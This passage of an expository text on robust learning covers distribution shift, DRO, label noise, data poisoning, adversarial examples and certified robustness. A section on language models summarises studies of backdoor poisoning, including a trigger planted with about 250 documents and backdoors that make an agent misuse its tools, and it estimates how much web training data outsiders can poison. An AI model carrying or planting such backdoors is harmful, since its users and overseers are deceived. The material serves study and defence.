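$$k_\tau = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H},\,k\ge 0} k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h)] - \tau \le k\,W_1(Q,\hat{P})\ \text{ for every } Q$$

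where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. Since the condition also applies to $Q=\hat{P}$, the average training loss cannot be above $\tau$. A higher $\tau$ allows a smaller $k_\tau$, so the loss grows more slowly under a shift.

### How large should the radius be?

Earlier bounds for DRO only got worse as the radius grew, which made the best choice look like a radius of zero. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss on the target instead, meaning the amount by which the trained model's expected loss exceeds that of the best model for the target. Let $D = W_1(p_S,p_T)$ be the size of the shift, and let the loss change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between examples. With high probability, the excess loss is at most

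$$\text{ERM: } L D + C \qquad \text{DRO: } L\max(D-r,\,0) + \Lambda_r + C \qquad \text{Satisficing: } k_\tau D + \varepsilon + C$$

$C$ covers the difference between the lowest possible losses on source and target, plus a statistical error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, with slightly different constants for each method. $\Lambda_r$ is the largest possible increase in the best source model's loss within radius $r$ of the source. For satisficing, $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which $\tau$ exceeds the lowest possible training loss, and $k_\tau$ is at most $L$.

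Take $L = 0.3$ and $D = 0.2$, as in the earlier Wasserstein example for a fixed model, and invent some values for $\Lambda_r$. Leaving out $C$, the bounds are:

| Radius $r$ | Shift not covered, $L\max(D-r,0)$ | Penalty $\Lambda_r$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The best radius in the table equals the size of the shift. This holds generally, because the penalty cannot grow faster than $L$ per unit of radius, so covering more of the actual shift never raises the bound. A radius larger than the shift adds only penalty and can push the bound above ERM's. To choose the best radius, the hospital would therefore need to know how far the new images will be from the old ones before seeing them.

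Of the two robust methods, DRO has the smaller bound when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and satisficing has the smaller bound when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. The condition Li and colleagues give for the second case is that the assumed size is at most $1-k_\tau/L$ times the true size, which is a third when $L = 0.3$ and $k_\tau = 0.2$. In their simulated supply network, satisficing cost less than DRO when advance orders were cheap and the planners had greatly underestimated the rise in demand. This advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive.

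A lower upper bound on error doesn't prove a lower error, and a simple example in the same work shows how little DRO may change. A model chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and has a loss of $|1-xz|$. In the source data, $z$ is always 1, so ERM chooses $x=1$. DRO also chooses $x=1$ for any radius below 1, so it adds no protection. Satisficing with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ chooses $x=0.4$. If $z$ becomes 3, satisficing has a loss of 0.2 and ERM has a loss of 2, but if $z$ stays at 1, satisficing has a loss of 0.6 and ERM has none.

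### Comparisons with ERM

Villuendas and colleagues tested Wasserstein DRO on two planning problems, routing traffic and choosing a cheap network of connections. Losses on new data were higher than training losses for ERM's solutions and lower for the robust solutions. The theory predicts this, but these planning problems are very different from image classification.

The most influential comparison for classifiers is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). It introduced DomainBed, a test of methods that train on several domains and then predict on an unseen one. The test covered seven datasets and nine algorithms. With careful implementation, ERM matched or beat the best results then known. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since the developer has no target data for choosing them. WILDS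 followed in 2021 with shifts from real applications, including the Camelyon17 tissue images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists both among the independent comparisons that gave mixed results and sometimes found ERM as good as the specialised methods.

Much of ERM's success comes from better pretrained networks. *ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning and the choice of pretrained network, and outperformed the best specialised methods of the time. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that simply using a more modern pretrained network beat existing adaptation methods by 10.7% on one set of images and 5.5% on another. *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) found that ERM was competitive with methods that enforce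 invariance when a large pretrained model was available.

Tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications, give a more direct test of DRO. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of source and target distributions from eight datasets, using 90,000 configurations. In the 2025 revision, they report that the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the model type and settings mattered more than the shape or radius of the DRO set. The robust methods may have had no advantage partly because concept shifts were the most common type, although most research concentrates on covariate shift. The training data do not show how the relation between input and label will change, and preparing for the worst change is of little use if a different one occurs.

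Even so, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary that uses customer churn as its example, recommends DRO to account for unseen shifts. Given Wang and colleagues' results, a developer who follows this advice should still compare DRO with well-tuned ERM.

Newer results do not always favour ERM. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight methods designed for such data, none of which is a standard form of DRO or IRM. The best method beat ERM by 1 point at judging whether a speaker's sentiment was positive (66.6% against 65.6%), and the best method for diagnosing motor faults beat it by 8.3 points (78.2% against 69.9%). The study describes the gains as marginal in general, but that description doesn't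 fit the motor task.

No method was best on every test. One that scored highest on several action-recognition tests scored lowest on motor faults, below ERM. All nine methods were also far less accurate on motor faults than a network trained on the target data, which diagnosed 99.9% of them correctly. Under one operating condition, none of the nine diagnosed much more than half of the faults correctly.

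### When the groups are known

Robust methods succeed most clearly when the shift changes the proportions of groups. The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is a shortcut for identifying the type of bird. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 63.2% for the ordinary baseline and 86.0% for group DRO.

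Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, obtained a similar gain just by sampling the groups equally often during training. He also tried this without group labels, using approximate groups instead. To form them, he blurred each training image after ordinary training and checked whether the prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds but for fewer than 8% of the others, probably because the network had memorised the unusual ones individually.

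| Group | Training images | Accuracy, ERM | Balanced, estimated groups | Balanced, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Overall test accuracy also rose, from 85.8% with ERM to 92.3% with the true groups. But unusual backgrounds are much more common in the test set than in the training set. Weighting the four accuracies by the training proportions gives 97.0% for ERM and 95.3% for balanced training. This is the same choice as between models A and B, and balanced training scores higher on the benchmark because the test set includes the shift it is designed to handle. Kumar's results come from one training run on one dataset.

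Large pretrained models have the same weakness. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables and predict on a new one by reading its labelled rows, without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them and found the same relation between source and target performance as in older tabular models.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated data in which two large groups made up 90% of the training rows and two small groups made up the other 10%. When all four groups were equally common in the test data, TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, had an average accuracy of about 66% but only 31% on its worst group. For a typical case from a small group, 23% of the model's attention (the weight it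 gives to each labelled row) went to rows from the same group.

They then estimated groups by clustering and applied group DRO to the 0.016% of the model's parameters that control this attention. The typical figure rose to 56%. Across five real benchmarks, the adapted model had a much higher average worst-group accuracy than the original, and its mean accuracy over the groups remained competitive. So a robust objective can improve a strong pretrained model, at least for this kind of shift.

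The gains depend on details that the formulas don't specify. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) balanced the groups by discarding examples, repeating them or weighting the loss. The choice greatly affected worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) trained only final layers, on the same frozen features. ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%, and the robust methods averaged 63% to 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs that fell below a minimum set for their method.

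Worst-case training also protects only the groups the developer has named. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the mix of species within the smaller Waterbirds groups changed between training and testing. Most of the robust methods compared lost notable worst-group accuracy, but the study's own method, which also allows for changes within groups, did not.

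### How reliable are the comparisons?

A method's rank on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its rank on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. Across all methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets.

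Part of the reason is that some benchmarks hardly test for shortcuts. Bell and colleagues measured this by training one model with ERM and another with each group weighted equally, and comparing the probabilities that the two gave to the right answers in the worst group:

$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{ERM model})}$$

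A high $K$ means that the shortcut makes the task much harder. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.35 for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the worst group's predictions worse. A method's failure on NICO++ is therefore weak evidence against using it where shortcuts are the main problem, and success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will help with other kinds of shift.

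Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that does best on the benchmark with the most similar $K$. In their trials, this gave or tied for the best result on five of eight datasets. The differences were mostly small, but on one dataset it led to a method almost eight points worse than the alternative. Group DRO and simple reweighting or resampling did well fairly consistently, so they are a reasonable first choice for a hospital that knows its groups.

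Choosing a method's settings is also difficult. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land in its training set but 133 in the validation set used to choose settings. A real archive would rarely have more of these examples for validation than for training. Delzer and Bender therefore tested methods on small image datasets in which the shortcut was very strong in the validation data too. The small groups had so few examples that validation scores became an unreliable way to choose a model. Many methods also needed group labels, and an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when they were very unequal in size.

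The methods that did best in Delzer and Bender's study use explanations of the model's decisions. The most consistent one generates slightly altered images that reverse the classifier's answer and adds them to the training data to break the link between shortcut and label. Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO only to correct a model that had already learned the shortcut, so this result may understate how well it works when used from the start of training.

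The same difficulty would affect the choice between A and B. If the hospital had only 10 labelled images from the new scanner for validation, and the two models' errors were independent, A would make no more mistakes than B about 49% of the time, even though its error rate is more than twice B's. The hospital would need more of these images to choose reliably, and could then also train on some of them.

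## How much corrupted training data can a learner survive?

Choosing a good training method is of limited use if the training data are wrong. A hospital archive may contain noisy images from a worn detector, a temperature typed as 371 instead of 37.1, and a scan on which a radiologist overlooked a faint pneumonia. The damage depends on how large such errors are and whether they follow a pattern, and it can be much greater if somebody introduces them on purpose.

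### Wrong labels

Random mistakes in the labels do surprisingly little harm. Suppose each recorded diagnosis is wrong with probability $\eta$, whatever the image shows. A classifier with risk $R$ disagrees with the record when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

If 5% of the diagnoses are wrong, model A, with a true error of 2%, seems to err on 6.8% of images, and model B, with 3.2%, on 7.9%. Both figures are too high, but A's is still lower, as it would be for any fraction $\eta$ of wrong labels below 50%. With enough data, ERM therefore still finds a good classifier. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents a proof by Angluin and Laird in which the sufficient number of training examples grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. That is 2.8 times as many for 20% wrong labels and 25 times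 as many for 40%.

A large network may have too little data for this averaging to work. It can memorise the wrong labels instead, as the networks of Sanyal and colleagues did. Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. If the software that labels images by extracting diagnoses from reports misses most pneumonias hidden behind the heart, a predictor trained by ERM learns to miss them too, and adding more images labelled the same way does not help.

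### The breakdown point

A measurement can be wrong by any amount, whereas a diagnosis recorded as 0 or 1 can be off by at most 1. The five invented body temperatures 36.8, 37.0, 37.1, 37.3 and 37.3 °C have a mean and median of 37.1 °C. If a clerk enters the third as 371, the mean rises to 103.9 °C, but the median rises only to 37.3 °C.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest share of the data that can be corrupted without making its result arbitrarily wrong. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single corrupted value can move it anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. With two of the five temperatures wrong, it still lies between the lowest and highest correct values, but three wrong ones can move it anywhere.

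ERM inherits these properties from its loss function. Suppose the model predicts the same number for everybody. Squared loss then returns the mean of the training labels, and absolute loss returns the median. The Huber loss combines the two. For an error of $r = y - h(x)$ and a threshold $\delta$ that the developer chooses, it is

$$\ell_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

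Under squared loss, an example's influence on the result grows in proportion to its error. The Huber loss caps that influence at $\delta$. Minimising it with $\delta = 1$ gives 37.35 for the list with the typing error. Pfau and Jung point out that the result approaches the median as $\delta$ shrinks to zero.

### Extreme inputs

The Huber loss caps the effect of a wrong label, but not that of a wrong input. Suppose a model predicts a drug dose as $w$ times body weight. In suitable units, 100 patients each have a weight of 1 and a dose of 1, so the right slope is $w = 1$. For one more patient, the clerk enters the weight in grams instead of kilograms, so it appears as 1,000. In a linear model, an example's influence on the slope is its capped error times its input. The bad record can therefore have up to 1,000 times the cap, while the other 100 patients together have at most 100 times the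 cap. Training with the Huber loss at $\delta = 1$ returns a slope of about 0.001, and so does absolute loss. For linear regression, both losses have a breakdown point of zero. (Pixels are less of a problem, since their brightness has a fixed range.)

A trimmed loss handles extreme inputs as well as extreme labels. It ignores the $k$ examples with the highest losses:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{i=1}^{m-k}\ell_{(i)}(h)$$

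where $\ell_{(1)}(h) \le \ell_{(2)}(h) \le \dots$ are the losses of $h$ on the training examples in increasing order. With $k=1$, training drops the record in grams and returns the right slope. But finding the best examples to drop is computationally hard in general, and the developer has to guess $k$. Trimming also removes correct examples that are merely difficult. If the hospital dropped every image that its classifier gets wrong, it would lose 11% of the new-scanner images and only 1% of the old-scanner ones. And if a network has memorised a wrong label, the loss on that example is low, so trimming keeps it.

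### The malicious-noise limit

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into the training data. The EU AI Act names it among the attacks that high-risk systems may need protection against. The standard mathematical model of poisoning is malicious noise, which Valiant proposed in 1985. Each training example is a clean draw from $p$ with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise, an adversary who knows everything about the learner can supply any input and label.

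Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $e$ for every distribution if the corrupted share of the training data is $e/(1+e)$ or more. For a target error of 2%, the limit is $0.02/1.02$, or 1.96%.

Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Suppose there are only two possible images, and that clean data is 98% the common one and 2% the rare one. The common image has a known diagnosis, but the rare one could show pneumonia or not. The adversary always supplies the rare image with the wrong diagnosis. Out of 100,000 training examples with 1.96% corruption, about 1,961 show the rare image with the right label and about 1,961 show it with the wrong one. The data look the same whichever diagnosis is right, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 2%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the two labels stay equally common.

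Plain ERM does about as well as this limit permits. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) notes that, with enough data, ERM's worst-case error is about $\eta/(1-\eta)$. No predictor that always gives the same answer to the same input can guarantee less. Blanc proves that predictors that answer partly at random can halve this error. In the example, tossing a coin for the rare image is wrong half the time, so the overall error is 1% whichever diagnosis is right. A hospital would presumably prefer software that reports a probability of 50% to software that tosses a coin.

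An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt can cause an error rate about twice the share of labels corrupted. Suppose new-scanner images make up 10% of the archive, and a saboteur reverses slightly more than half of their diagnoses, or about 5.1% of all labels. If the model class contains a classifier that is right on old-scanner images and wrong on every new-scanner one, ERM selects it over the correct classifier, and the error rate is 10%. Diochnos constructs a similar case for a simple class of functions. If the saboteur could reverse only a randomly chosen 5.1% of labels, ERM would need no more data than it does for random mistakes.

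### Defences and what they can prove

The malicious-noise limit applies to learners that must work for every distribution. A defence can beat this limit by making assumptions about the clean data, or it can guarantee something other than low error.

Outlier removal deletes suspicious examples before training. If a filter accepts only examples within a distance $r$ of a fixed centre, and planted examples make up a share $\eta$ of those it accepts, they can move the average by at most $2\eta r$. This guarantee is weak when there are many features. Suppose the clean data have 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. A typical clean example is then about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ units from the centre, so $r$ must be at least that large. An attacker who places 2% of the data 32 units away, all in the same direction, moves the average by 0.63 units, even though none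 of these examples is unusually far from the centre. Taking the median of each feature separately is no better, since an attacker can move every median by about 0.026, a combined distance of 0.8 units over 1,000 features.

Robust mean estimation detects planted examples by their combined effect on the variance, which in the attacker's direction is about 21 instead of 1. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes the most extreme examples along it, and repeats this until no direction has more variance than clean data should. Any planted examples that remain cannot move the average far without increasing the variance again. For normally distributed data with a known spread, the error is at most of order $\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}$. This is about 0.04 for 2% corruption, up to a constant, and it does not grow with the number of features. The method can also protect training,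 because each training step follows an average over examples. But the proof requires knowing how much clean data vary, which is hard to check for a deep network. Pfau and Jung observe that it can be difficult to tell outliers from natural variation.

Voting needs no assumption about the clean data. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets them vote. The part an image goes into must depend only on the image itself, so that adding an image does not move the others. Each planted image then affects only one classifier, so it can change at most one vote.

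Suppose the hospital divides 100,000 images into 100 parts, and for a certain patient 80 classifiers vote for pneumonia and 20 against. Each planted image can narrow this lead of 60 by at most two votes, so 29 planted images cannot reverse the result. This certificate covers one prediction and holds for any poison and any type of network. It requires training to be exactly reproducible, with fixed random seeds, because otherwise randomness in training could also change votes.

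The certificate proves that planting up to 29 images would not have changed the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Each classifier also learns from only 1,000 images, which usually lowers accuracy. Splitting the archive into more parts can extend the certificate to more planted images, but it leaves each classifier with less data. The 29 images are only 0.03% of the archive, far below the malicious-noise limit of 1.96%.

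### The 2025 study of language models

Language models are especially exposed to poisoning because much of their training text comes from public websites that strangers can edit. An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous number of documents for a large model.

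Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

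With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and in some fine-tuning experiments almost removed them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive realistic later stages. Anthropic also stresses that the backdoors were simple and their effects low-stakes.

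Later work supports the main finding but adds conditions. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which a backdoor made an AI agent misuse its tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but the number needed was much higher than in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number fixed and found that success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used, so 250 is not a safety threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor survived clean later training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, and that it was much weaker at lower shares. Because the total amount of text was the same throughout, this result is consistent with success depending on either the number of poisoned examples or their share.

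### Count or share?

These results are consistent with the malicious-noise limit, which concerns average error. Poisoning 0.00016% of the data can hardly change that average, but a backdoor can work without changing it. The proof of the limit required as many wrong labels as right ones for the rare image. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, there are no right examples to outnumber. Adding clean text then lowers the poisoned share without adding any evidence about how to respond to the trigger. This is probably one reason why the number of poisoned examples matters so much for backdoors, though it doesn't explain why the threshold was between 100 and 250.

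For the same reason, a test score is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model's accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share, so poisoning 1% of the data has an effect on the order of 0.01%. In the paper's theory, a smaller share still makes an attack harder, but less so for models that learn their own features, as deep networks do. Seddik and Seddik consider this weaker dependence consistent with the near-constant count.

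The poisoned share of the training data is the better predictor of damage to overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text containing larger amounts of poison and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. This damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

Whether to measure corruption as a share or a number also depends on its source. A faulty scanner damages a share of a hospital's images, however many it collects, while an employee with brief access to the archive can add a fixed number. On the web, an attacker may be able to reach a share of the documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that outsiders could plant text in 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. This is about twice Wikipedia's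 share of the documents in one large training collection. If the reachable share stays constant as training sets grow, while the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack barely rises, larger training sets are easier to poison.

The voting certificate also covers a fixed number of planted documents. To guarantee an answer against 250 of them, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 separately trained models. A hospital could train that many small classifiers, but training that many large language models would be prohibitively expensive.

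## Can small changes to an input be proved harmless?

An attacker without access to the training data cannot poison it, but can alter the images they submit to the finished classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit two groups with discovering such examples. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues showed that small malicious changes could get inputs past support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found that changes too small to see could make deep networks misclassify photographs.

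Proving that no such change exists requires a definition of "small". A classifier $h$ is locally robust at an input $x$, with radius $\epsilon$, if

$$h(x') = h(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$$

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an input by either the largest change to any single feature or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, the largest change is 0.01 and the Euclidean distance is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$.

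### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how an invisible change can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose it computes a score $s(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and reports pneumonia if the score is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

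$$\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the sum is 100, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the score moves by 1. An X-ray's score drops from 0.8 to −0.2, and the classifier no longer reports pneumonia. If changes of the same size went up or down at random, most would cancel out and the score would typically move by only 0.01. Testing a classifier on noisy images is therefore a poor way to find out whether an attacker could fool it.

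The same formula gives a certificate. If the score is further from zero than $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, no change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel can reverse the answer. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but attackers can still apply the same idea by computing the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. They take a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, then repeat the process, keeping the total change within the allowed distance.

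### Adversarial training

ERM takes no account of these changes, because it measures the loss only on the training images as they are. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on the worst altered version of each image:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big((x^{(r)}+\delta,\,y^{(r)}),\,h\big)$$

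The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging change $\delta$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand it.

For a linear model that predicts a number and has absolute loss, the inner problem has an exact solution. A change of up to $\epsilon$ per feature can move the prediction by up to $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$ in either direction, and the attacker picks the direction that makes the error larger. Hence

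$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} |y - h(x+\delta)| = |y - h(x)| + \epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any feature. The last term is the same for every example, so adversarial training here is just ERM with an added penalty on the weights. The penalty is 1 for the 10,000 weights of 0.01, but only 0.01 for a model with a single weight of 1. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strongly predictive features over many weak ones.

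For a deep network, developers can only approximate the inner maximisation, usually with a few gradient steps. As Brau and colleagues point out, training then minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which does not guarantee a robust network. Longer training can make the network less robust. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), accuracy under attack on test images peaked soon after epoch 100 and then fell.

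The public leaderboard RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model, from 2024, was trained with 300 million generated images. Brau and colleagues still listed its result as the state of the art in October 2026.

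Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. The leaderboard lists several such cases, including one model whose accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an additional attack and another whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Following the range of values through the network

A proof has to cover every allowed change, including those that no attack has tried. Bound propagation does this by computing the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose an attacker can change one feature by an amount $u$ between −1 and 1, and a very small network computes

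$$a = \max(0,u), \qquad b = \max(0,-u), \qquad s = 1.5 - a - b$$

and reports pneumonia if $s$ is positive. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so $s$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Since this range includes negative values, the proof fails. But $s$ never actually falls below 0.5, because $a$ and $b$ cannot both be 1 at the same time. The calculation ignored the fact that both depend on $u$.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If $u$ is zero or more, then $b = 0$. If $u$ is zero or less, then $a = 0$. In both cases $s$ is at least 0.5, so the answer is "pneumonia" for every allowed change.

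Many networks consist largely of units like $a$ and $b$. If $n$ of them can be either zero or positive, there may be $2^n$ cases to check. Good verifiers avoid most of these by using tighter bounds that account for how each value depends on the input, and they split the problem into cases only where necessary. A complete verifier continues until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks.

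*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that in July 2026 the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

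These success rates don't carry over to arbitrary networks. The participants voted on which sets of problems to include, and most of the networks had fewer than ten million parameters. One set of problems came from a harder test, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 5% of the checks overall, and on 14% for one classifier.

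The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Rounding is another difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers when they run networks. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that other software could check.

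### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network can also be built so that certificates are easy to compute. Suppose its list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, so it moves by at most $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance in the input. Let the margin be the difference between the highest score and the second highest. The answer then cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

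The $\sqrt{2}$ allows for a change that lowers one score while raising the other. Computing this radius requires running the network only once.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is tiny. Developers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, for example by restricting the weight matrices to rotations and reflections, which do not stretch anything. They must also train for large margins. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's margin on one CIFAR-10 image fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

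Until recently, such networks were small and did poorly on large datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion parameters and raised the share of ImageNet images for which the answer is both correct and certified, though that share is still below half.

A bug in the software can invalidate a certificate even if the theorem behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one certification program uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

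### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that is now standard. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the next most common has probability $p_B$, the result of the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

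$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When there are only two possible answers, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$.

The formula covers the worst case, in which $f$ changes its answer across a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, and an attacker has to move the image that far to tie the vote.

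Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so it has to be estimated from a sample. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If 9,900 of the copies give the same answer, the lower confidence limit for $p_A$ is about 98.7%, and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to about 1.11. Even if all 10,000 copies give the same answer, the radius is only 1.6. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the hospital would have to use the vote for its diagnoses instead of running the classifier once.

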